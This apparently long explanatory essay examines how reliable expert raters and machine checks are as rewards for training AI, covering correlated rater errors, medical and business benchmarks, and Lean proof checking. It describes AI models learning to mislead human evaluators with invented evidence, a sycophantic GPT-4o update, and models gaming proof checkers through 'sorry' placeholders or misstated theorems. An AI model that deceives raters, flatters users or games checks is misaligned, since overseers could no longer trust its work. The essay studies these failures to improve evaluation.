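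Financial analysts agree with one another much less than the members of any of these panels do. To value a company, an analyst forecasts its future cash and discounts it at a rate that reflects risk. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, found 65 companies that two or three analysts had valued independently, and graded each analyst's spreadsheet using another's as the answer key. The median score was 0.33, meaning a third of the quantities compared fell within the usual tolerances. With tolerances four times as wide, a third of the pairs still scored below 0.70.

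Analysts agreed most about numbers they could look up. The risk-free interest rate matched in 66% of pairs, forecast revenue for the next year in 47%, the implied share price in 24% and the overall discount rate in 13%. The discount rate combines several of the other estimates, so small differences can add up. The median gap between two analysts' discount rates was about 1.5 percentage points. If cash flows grow at 2.5% a year forever, raising the discount rate by that much, from 8% to 9.5%, lowers their value by 21%.

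A developer who used one analyst's valuation as the answer key would therefore train a model to imitate that analyst's assumptions. Lu and colleagues instead check the mechanical parts exactly, such as whether the balance sheet balances, and accept discount rates within a range drawn from professional practice. Under this scheme, senior analysts averaged 88 out of 100, junior analysts 66 and finance students 43, so the scores seem to track expertise.

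### What more raters can fix

If three raters make independent mistakes and are each right with probability p, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. Seven such raters reach 87.4%, and with enough of them accuracy approaches 100%.

Now suppose the raters share a misconception that makes all of them wrong on 20% of items. On the other 80% each is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. Looking at one rater's record, a developer would see no difference between the two situations. Their majorities behave very differently:

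| Raters | Independent mistakes | Shared misconception on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.5% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 80.0% |

Adding more raters never raises the figure above 80%. The first few extra raters help almost as much as they would if the raters were independent, so a developer who tried three and saw an improvement might wrongly expect the next twenty to help too.

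Errors don't have to be identical to have this effect. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judging by how much its vote share fluctuates:

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their votes. At a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Votes from AI models can be much more correlated than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI graders provided about as much information as two independent ones.

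Combining real doctors' diagnoses can still work very well. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 teaching cases that doctors and medical students had diagnosed independently online. The researchers combined the participants' ranked lists of diagnoses and counted a list as correct if its top three included the case author's diagnosis. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, pairs 75% and groups of nine 85.6%. Groups of nine from outside a case's specialty were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 66.3% for individual specialists in that field.

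Diagnosis suits pooling because many wrong answers are possible. Doctors who miss the right disease tend to name different wrong ones, while those who get it right all name the same one. On a yes-or-no question, however, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. The teaching cases also treated the case author's diagnosis as the truth, so if the group shared the author's misconception, its wrong answer would have counted as a success.

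### What agreement says about accuracy

Suppose two raters are each right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Two raters who are 70% accurate agree 58% of the time, and two who are 90% accurate agree 82% of the time. A developer who knows how often they agree could apparently work backwards to how accurate they are, provided they do better than guessing. (The formula gives the same agreement for raters who are right 10% of the time.)

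This inference fails when raters share mistakes. The raters in the example above always agree on the 20% of items where they share a misconception, and they agree on 78% of the rest, which makes 82.5% overall. Inferring their accuracy from that figure as if their errors were independent gives 90%, but their true accuracy is 70%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the problem in a formula. If two raters have error rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

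P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two raters are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong 9% of the time. The shared misconception raises this to 21%, a correlation of 0.58. But measuring that correlation requires ground truth, and a developer who had ground truth for every item would not need the raters. When Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of AI models on claims with known answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Nobody has a comparable figure for experts grading expert-level work.

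Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two raters both say that drug A is safer than drug B, and both say in answer to a separate question that B is safer than A, each has made a mistake. A misconception that they apply consistently can't be found this way because it produces no contradiction.

Disagreement between raters is more informative about their accuracy than agreement, at least when the question has a right answer. If two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. A 22.5% disagreement rate therefore means their average accuracy is at most 88.75%. The agreement rate gives no useful minimum for accuracy, because both raters could be wrong on every question where they agree.

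### Noise to remove or information to keep

All of this assumes that there is a right answer. RLHF usually makes the same assumption, because it pools everyone's comparisons into a single score, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes. This treats a lone dissenter's judgment as a small amount of noise.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept this approach when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views and are asked a well-designed question. Otherwise the remedy depends on the cause. If raters have no real opinion, the developer should discard or downweight their answers. If they read "helpful" in different ways, the developer should fix the question. The developer should use a reward that represents several views only if raters have a stable difference in values. Removing the most inconsistent raters from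 one set of harm ratings reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

The case for keeping experts' disagreement is strongest in psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Even after they had practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, the intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from just 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses to ADHD, although clinical guidance on suicide is more prescriptive.

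Agreement was lowest on whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that she gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the lenient one gave a 4. This pattern comes from different standards, not carelessness, so hiring thirty more psychiatrists would only show how many hold each view.

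Jafari and colleagues conclude that more calibration could not resolve such differences, because one expert would have to abandon her clinical philosophy. This seems too strong for disclaimers. A developer could require one in every response, and both psychiatrists could reliably check for it even if they disagreed with the rule. HealthBench's physicians, who judged specific written criteria, hardly differed in strictness. But agreement would then rise because the developer had settled the question, and the data would no longer show that a competent psychiatrist objected. The study also had only three raters, who scored each response once, so it cannot show how much of their remaining disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent.

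### What each view implies for a reward

If disagreement is noise, the developer should average it out. When experts differ only in strictness, asking each of them to compare responses works well to remove the difference. A psychiatrist who marks everything one point lower than her colleagues will still prefer the same response out of two as they do. Her strictness skews the result if she rates one response and a more lenient colleague rates the other.

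If experts really disagree, averaging their judgments hides how strongly they disagree. When they split evenly between two responses, the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, whether the experts can't tell them apart or half of them consider each one dangerous. In the second case, the reward favors neither response even though the experts care about the difference.

A reward model can instead predict the spread of expert opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) trains one to produce many possible scores for a response, and these scores form separate clusters more often where human raters are more divided. Other reward models, surveyed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), predict an average and a variance. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because 73 of 100 experts could prefer response A to response B when the gap in quality and the variation in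 taste are both small, or when both are twice as large. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* therefore adds coarse ratings of each response's quality.

The developer must still turn the spread of ratings into a reward for training the model. Suppose one psychiatrist rates a warm response without a disclaimer 5 and another rates it 2, while both rate a bland response with a disclaimer 3. A reward based on the average rating favours the warm response, 3.5 to 3, but one based on the lowest rating favours the bland response, 3 to 2. Neither choice is neutral, and in conversations about suicide it could affect who gets help. Jafari and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person or having the model respond more cautiously, although psychiatrists may also disagree about which response is more cautious.

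The valuation benchmark accepts a range, so a model isn't penalized for matching one competent analyst rather than another. But a model can earn that reward by learning an industry's typical discount rates, without working out the right one for the company. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on attempts at their training tasks, its valuations improved, but it remained weaker at financial judgement than at building the spreadsheet.

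Keeping the spread of opinion doesn't help when every expert shares a misconception. Their ratings then cluster tightly around the wrong answer, and a reward model that predicts the spread will be as confident as it is when the experts are all correct.

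## Experts judging work as good as their own

Even a doctor with no misconceptions may struggle to judge a model's treatment plans if they are better than her own. She can still rank two plans correctly if judging a plan takes less skill than writing one. No proof checker or test suite can confirm this for treatment plans, market strategies or legal memos, so the evidence has to come from experiments with experts.

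### Why checking should be easier

Checking work is easier than producing it because the checker only has to examine one possibility instead of searching through many. A driver with 20 deliveries can make them in more than two quintillion different orders. Finding a good order is hard, but anyone can add up the distances for two proposed routes and see which is shorter. Similarly, a doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can look it up once a model has named it and see whether the symptoms fit.

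Some claims are harder to check. Adding up distances can show that a route is under 100 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest possible. That is a claim about all the other routes, and nobody knows a quick way to check it for every map. Professional work is similarly hard to check for omissions. A lawyer can confirm in minutes that a precedent exists and supports a memo's claim, but she has to redo much of the research to be sure that the memo hasn't left out a decisive precedent.

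Routes also have a length that everyone measures the same way, but comparing two treatment plans takes judgement as well as time, because one may lower the risk of relapse while the other has milder side effects. Checking work can therefore be much faster than producing it and still be unreliable. GDPval's graders took about a quarter as long as the work itself, yet they agreed only 71% of the time.

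### Doctors who score below the model

HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark, seems at first to show that doctors can no longer judge the best models. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases, and in each the model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case. The final score runs from 0 to 100 and is adjusted for length, because length can sway automated grading.

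OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores:

| Who wrote the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

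Doctors' low scores for writing replies don't disqualify them as graders. Recognising a good point is easier than thinking of it, and several people think of more points than one, which is how doctors could fall so far short of a standard that doctors wrote. Suppose each doctor independently thinks of 44% of the points that matter in a case. Three doctors writing a rubric together would list 1 − 0.56³, or 82%, of them. Any of the three could then use the list to grade a reply that is better than her own.

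The rubrics are limited by what the doctors who wrote them know. A model earns nothing for spotting a drug interaction that none of those doctors considered, and a reply based on evidence they haven't seen may even lose marks. The scores show that GPT-5.4 covered more of what doctors consider important, but they don't measure whether patients would do better on its advice. They could become a less reliable guide to patient outcomes as models learn things that the doctors don't know.

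There are several other reasons for caution. GPT-5.4 alone led the physicians by only 4.4 points, and the other 10.9 points of the lead appeared when it ran in the clinicians' workspace, which includes a search tool for medical literature. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the workspace and how much from the benchmark's design. OpenAI also tested its own models, although it has published the data so that others can repeat the test. A physician writing to a colleague may also leave out what the colleague obviously knows. Adjusting for length can penalise a wordy model, but it doesn't credit the physician for a warning she left out.

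The choice of cases probably did not favour the models. About a third came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

A direct comparison avoids some of the problems with rubrics, because graders can reward a good point that nobody wrote down in advance. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote replies, again with unlimited time and web access but no AI. A separate panel compared them with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. It also found that the model missed warning signs or failed to ask for context less often than the physicians did.

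The medical newsletter AI-Rx objects that if experts with unlimited time lose to a model, the panel was probably rewarding communication, not clinical reasoning. But the experts could also lose because the model is better. The newsletter's main evidence is a study in which 21 models failed to give an adequate list of possible diagnoses in 80–100% of cases. The same models got the final diagnosis wrong in only 9–39% of cases, so they were doing more than writing well. The objection is still a reasonable worry about the ratings, because a panel can give a clearly written reply a higher mark for accuracy without checking it.

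Approval can also become too common to be informative. Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors test it on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, all but about 28. If these ratings were used as a pass-or-fail reward, the model would learn almost nothing, because the answers in nearly every group would all get the same reward. The figure also doesn't show whether the model makes almost no mistakes or makes mistakes that doctors rarely notice.

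### Cases with a known diagnosis

Each case in Microsoft's diagnostic study already has an established diagnosis, so the study doesn't rely on anyone's taste. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or model has to decide what to ask and which tests to order before naming a disease.

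*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) describes how the system's "orchestrator" has a language model simulate a panel of clinical experts working on the case together. It first chooses questions about the patient's history and the physical examination, then orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

Generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, against the system's 83%. EconoTimes adds that they scored 22% without those references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft compared the system with individual doctors, not teams of specialists, and the published cases are unusually confusing, so the 36% score is weak evidence of how physicians perform on an ordinary day in a clinic. Another study found a much smaller gap. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors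 in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians.

These scores measure how often doctors find the correct diagnosis themselves, but doctors might recognise a correct one far more often. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of the system's diagnoses, of which 83 are right and 17 wrong. She accepts 85% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. Her verdicts are correct about 81% of the time, compared with 83% if she accepted everything. On these numbers, a hospital that let her overrule the system would get slightly more diagnoses wrong.

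But the same verdicts could still help train the model. If acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection 0, a right diagnosis gets 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.40, so training favours right diagnoses. If the expert accepted everything, both would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing. An expert can therefore be less accurate than the model and still improve it, as long as her mistakes don't favour a particular kind of wrong answer. If she accepts a fashionable disease whenever the model suggests it, the model can learn to suggest it more often.

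### Business and legal advice

Experts do much better against models in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026). For this benchmark, 47 people with experience in finance, marketing, business or product management in Europe wrote 413 questions based on real cases they had worked on, such as a staffing decision that requires consulting a German works council. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do.

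Two experts graded every response without knowing which model had written it. They scored its facts, local knowledge, reasoning, communication and practicality from 1 to 5, marked each checklist item as met, partly met or missed, and ranked the responses. A response "solved" a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 and met at least 60% of the checklist. Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3% and the other four models between 18% and 34%. The authors also answered 33 of the questions themselves, with a solve rate of 92.4%.

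The gap between experts and models is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. The expert who wrote each answer had also written the checklist, and so knew what the graders would look for. These experts had also rewritten their questions and checklists, in about 30 attempts on average, until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This selects for points that models leave out. Some of those points will reflect real expertise, and others may reflect one expert's preferences.

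Fable 5 met 61.9% of checklist items on average, and a response needed 60% to pass, so a slightly different pass mark could change its solve rate considerably. On the five general qualities, it averaged 4.14 and the experts averaged 4.33.

The rankings are better evidence that the experts' answers were superior. Independent experts placed the human answer above those of all six models in 49 of 66 rankings (74%). These experts had not written the questions, but they could see the checklist, which may have influenced their preferences. So when a question comes from a case the writer knows first-hand, professionals seem able to beat the models, and other professionals can often tell. The models had only the question, without files or search tools.

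Telling two models' responses apart was harder. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement between graders with Kendall's τ, which compares how two people order the same items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For two experts' overall rankings, τ averaged 0.34, which means they ordered about 67% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Using a checklist of what to look for improved agreement slightly, raising τ to 0.43, or about 72% of pairs.

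The graders were also short of time. They spent about five hours on each question, which had six responses of around 7,500 words each, or 45,000 words in total. Reading that at 250 words a minute takes three hours, which leaves 20 minutes per response to check the facts, fill in the scores and decide on a rank. Graders could easily miss an error buried in the figures, even if every one of them was capable of finding it.

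Despite the noise, the experts produced a stable ranking of the models. About 100 questions were enough to separate each model from the next with reasonable statistical confidence, and the ten harshest and ten most lenient graders produced nearly the same order. A developer can rely on averages like these to choose between models, but needs many more verdicts to train a model on individual ones.

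Arnal and colleagues also had an AI grader, DeepSeek v4-Pro, assess every response in the same way:

| Model | Average score, experts | Average score, AI grader | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
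| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The AI grader ranked the models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences. It scored the three best models higher than the experts did and the three worst lower, and it was stricter than the experts on every model's checklist.

It also agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with one another, with a τ of 0.47 for overall rankings. Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that it represents expert opinion better than an expert does, and attribute the result to its more extreme scores. That can only be part of the explanation, because τ depends on the order of the responses, and stretching a scale doesn't change the order. A grader that recognised a strong model's style and always ranked that model first would often agree with experts, because the strong model usually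 is better. But it would miss the strong model's serious mistakes, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch.

In GDPval, lawyers compare a model's legal work with a human's without being told which is which. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, with nine comparisons each, so a model's legal score is based on 45 verdicts. Even if all 45 were independent, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The real margin is wider because the nine verdicts on a task share the same request and the same human memo, so a model that appears level with lawyers could be well ahead or well behind.

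### Judging outside one's own specialty

As two pieces of work get closer in quality, experts agree less about which is better. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five researchers to compare AI-written reports on questions in computer science. When one report came from a strong system and the other from a weak one, two researchers gave the same verdict 73% of the time. For the two best systems, this fell to 55%. (Ties were allowed, and a tie from only one of them counted as disagreement.)

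Hwang and colleagues then varied how well the researchers knew the subject. In one condition, the researchers chose existing questions in or near their own field. In the other, they each wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. An AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed the same reports. It matched the researchers' overall preferences less often when they knew the exact topic, agreeing with them 57% of the time on the questions they had written, compared with 65% on the existing ones.

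In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues tested whether the researchers would change their minds. They took the 20 questions with the largest disagreements, ten from each condition, and showed the researchers 151 cases where the AI grader had disagreed with them about whether part of a report was relevant. They included the grader's reasoning where available. The researchers could keep their own answer, switch to the grader's, or call the difference subjective.

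Researchers kept their answer only about 15–17% of the time, whether they were judging their own topics or topics near their specialty. Those judging topics near their specialty switched to the AI grader's answer significantly more often (p = 0.004), while those judging their own topics more often called the difference subjective. One possible reason is that people who know a topic well can see why a paragraph might matter to one reader and not another, whereas those with less knowledge may have no good reply to a plausible explanation.

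This is weak evidence of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's verdict when one would have judged better alone. Nobody established which answers were correct, so some of the switches may have been sensible corrections. The test also seems to treat the 151 disagreements as independent, although they came from 20 questions and at most five people, so the uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests.

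The pattern still matters for recruitment. A platform that sends a kidney question to a heart specialist can truthfully say that a physician reviewed it. If the specialist sees the AI grader's reasoning first, she may agree with it partly because it is convincing. A developer who uses that agreement to measure the grader's accuracy would then overestimate it, especially on the topics the reviewer knew least about.

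### Training a model to convince its raters

Training that rewards raters' approval can also make a model more convincing. The best-known experiment on this is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset, all with known answers. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Wen and colleagues compared their verdicts on answers from before and after RLHF.

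Although nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone, training made its answers more convincing without making them more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. The trained model defended wrong readings of a passage with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests people wrote to check them.

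Later work has weakened this evidence. In a 2025 LessWrong post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and ran it again, they found no support for the original claim. They still accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strongly ordinary RLHF produces this result. The 24.1 and 18.3 points are therefore poor estimates of what to expect from a commercial model, and even poorer estimates of what to expect when experts spend an hour or more on each verdict.

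The incentive has visibly affected a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

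## Mathematics and code: what machine checks settle and what they leave to experts

In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid many of the weaknesses of human approval by using proof checkers and test suites, because flattery does not affect their results. But somebody has to decide what the machine checks, and an expert may still reject work that passes.

### Three kinds of check

Matching a final answer to an answer key is the simplest check, but one answer can take many forms. "All real numbers except −4" means the same as (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), but a program that compares text would reject one if the key listed the other. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to match answers for 400 olympiad problems. Its verdict was the same as that of human experts on 791 of 800 solutions, and in eight of the nine disagreements it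 rejected a correct answer.

A matching answer earns a reward of 1, whether the model derived it, guessed it or made two mistakes that cancelled out. In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.2% of final answers right but only 17.6% of the marks on a harder set of problems that required full proofs. A model can therefore score well on final answers and still be poor at writing proofs. Because the two sets of problems differ, the results don't show how many of Gemini's correct answers rested on bad reasoning.

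A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose the tests for a function that should return the median of a list use [1, 2, 3] and [4, 6, 9]. A function that returns the middle item without sorting the list passes both. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns 1, but the median is 2. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, uses two sets of tests. One set should fail before the model's change and pass after it, which shows that the change fixed the problem. The other should pass both before and after, which guards against breaking something else. In training, a change usually earns a reward only if every test passes.

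A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee than testing does. In Lean, the one mathematicians use most, people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows logically from what came before. If the proof passes, the theorem holds in every case, including those nobody thought to test. A model can earn a reward of 1 for each theorem it proves.

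The developer has to set up this reward carefully. Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, so a model rewarded for compiling could earn the reward without proving anything. Listing the axioms a theorem depends on exposes this trick. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The developer writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the model submits its proof separately. Comparator confirms that the model hasn't altered the theorem or added axioms, and runs the proof through several independently written kernels. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean has had at least one bug that undermined its guarantee, so the extra kernels are a sensible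 precaution.

Even then, a person has to make sure that the theorem in the trusted file is the intended one.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because compiling a statement checks only that it is well-formed, not that it is true. No model can prove it, so a model in training would waste some attempts on it and get no reward.

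A slip that makes the theorem easier does more harm. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated it using a quirk of Lean's arithmetic. Natural numbers can't be negative, so when Lean subtracts a larger one from a smaller one, the result is 0. In simplified form, the misstated conjecture is:

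for every even n ≥ 6, there are primes p and q such that (p + q) − n = 0

With ordinary subtraction, p + q − n = 0 would mean that p + q equals n. In Lean, p = q = 3 satisfies the equation every time. For n = 20, the calculation is 6 − 20, which Lean evaluates as 0. The proof is short and valid, and it passed all six of comparator's kernel checks. When Karazoupis tried the same pair on 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, it failed for every one except 6.

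A model that found this proof during training would earn full reward for exploiting a typing mistake. Anyone who knows Lean could spot this mistake, but Karazoupis put it in a single line. A model can also exploit a statement that leaves part for it to fill in. Comparator's page on the Lean package site describes a challenge to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to some statement of the solver's choosing. The intended choice is "true" or "false", but a solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial.

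Honest translation also goes wrong. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turns whole mathematics papers into Lean. Everything it produced compiled with no missing proofs, but experts judged 21 of 494 items (about 4%) unfaithful to the source, though these had passed every automatic check. Xena describes a different mismatch in OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers. In about 38 of the 290 cases that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily get that impression from "checked in Lean".

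The written explanation may also differ from the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not follow the written proof published with it. Lean checked a complete proof, so the mismatch doesn't make the theorem false, but the check doesn't show that the written proof, the one people will read, is correct. If a developer rewards a model for the Lean proof alone, the model could earn the full reward even if its English explanation is wrong.

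Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general, so a perfect translator is impossible. Their proof is little help in estimating how often a good translator fails on ordinary papers, for which the 4% in *Paper2Lean* is more useful.

### Formalising the longest proof in mathematics

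Before 2026, people did most of the work of formalising proofs, which means translating them into a proof checker's language. Formalising the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines.

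The company Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification sorts all the finite simple groups into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

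The work exposed mistakes that expert readers had missed or left uncorrected. Most were minor, such as typing errors, wrong table entries and conditions that an author forgot to state. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published proofs, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and had to use a different one. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

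The experts did fairly well, since their list of groups was right all along. But a grader who already believes a theorem has less reason to check each step closely. If mathematicians can overlook a faulty argument in a famous proof, they can also overlook one in a model's proof.

With Lean checking the proof, experts don't need to read all 43.1 million lines, but they still need to read the theorem and understand what it means. Xena estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. Even so, when the post appeared in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

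Xena's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. A successful proof is good evidence that the statement's list of finite simple groups has no omissions, but poor evidence that it has no extras. If a slip in the definition of the largest sporadic group, the Monster, had produced some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a definition that was too broad would only add groups to the list, and "every finite simple group is on this list" would still be true.

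Some projects greatly reduce how much an expert has to read. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) places each assumption of a Lean theorem next to the matching passage in the paper, so the paper's author can confirm them one at a time without reading the Lean proof. It also marks any assumption that the paper leaves unstated. When its developers ran it on their own paper about neural causal models, it proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) formalised part of a landmark result in quantum computing theory. Its researchers worked with one of the people who wrote the original proof to check the main theorem and every definition it used, down to Lean's most basic terms.

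### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

Lean's kernel can't check a proof written in English. A developer who wants to reward such proofs needs mathematicians to grade them, or an AI grader trained on mathematicians' grades.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did the latter. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small gaps or errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They then trained an AI grader with the reward:

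reward = 1 − |grader's score − mathematician's score|

If a mathematician gave a proof 0 and the grader gave it 0.5, the grader earned 0.5.

A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the flaw it cites doesn't exist. So mathematicians also scored the grader's written criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a second grader that checks whether each reported flaw is real. When they added its verdict to the reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same.

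The grader's score then became the main reward for a model that writes proofs. The model also had to assess its own proof, and this assessment made up 24% of the reward. If its proof scored 0, the model could still earn 0.24 by identifying the real flaws and giving the proof a 0, but it earned nothing if it rated the proof as perfect.

As the writer improved, mathematicians needed longer to find the remaining mistakes. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the second grader check any flaws it reported. A proof with no confirmed flaw got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' labels, and they report that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgement. Mathematicians also graded the finished model's best proofs. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition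 in which the best human score was 90.

If each run has an independent 20% chance of detecting a flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 runs will detect it. But if the grader can't detect that kind of flaw, all 16 runs pass the proof. The automatic label is then 1, and the next version of the grader is trained to score the flawed proof as perfect.

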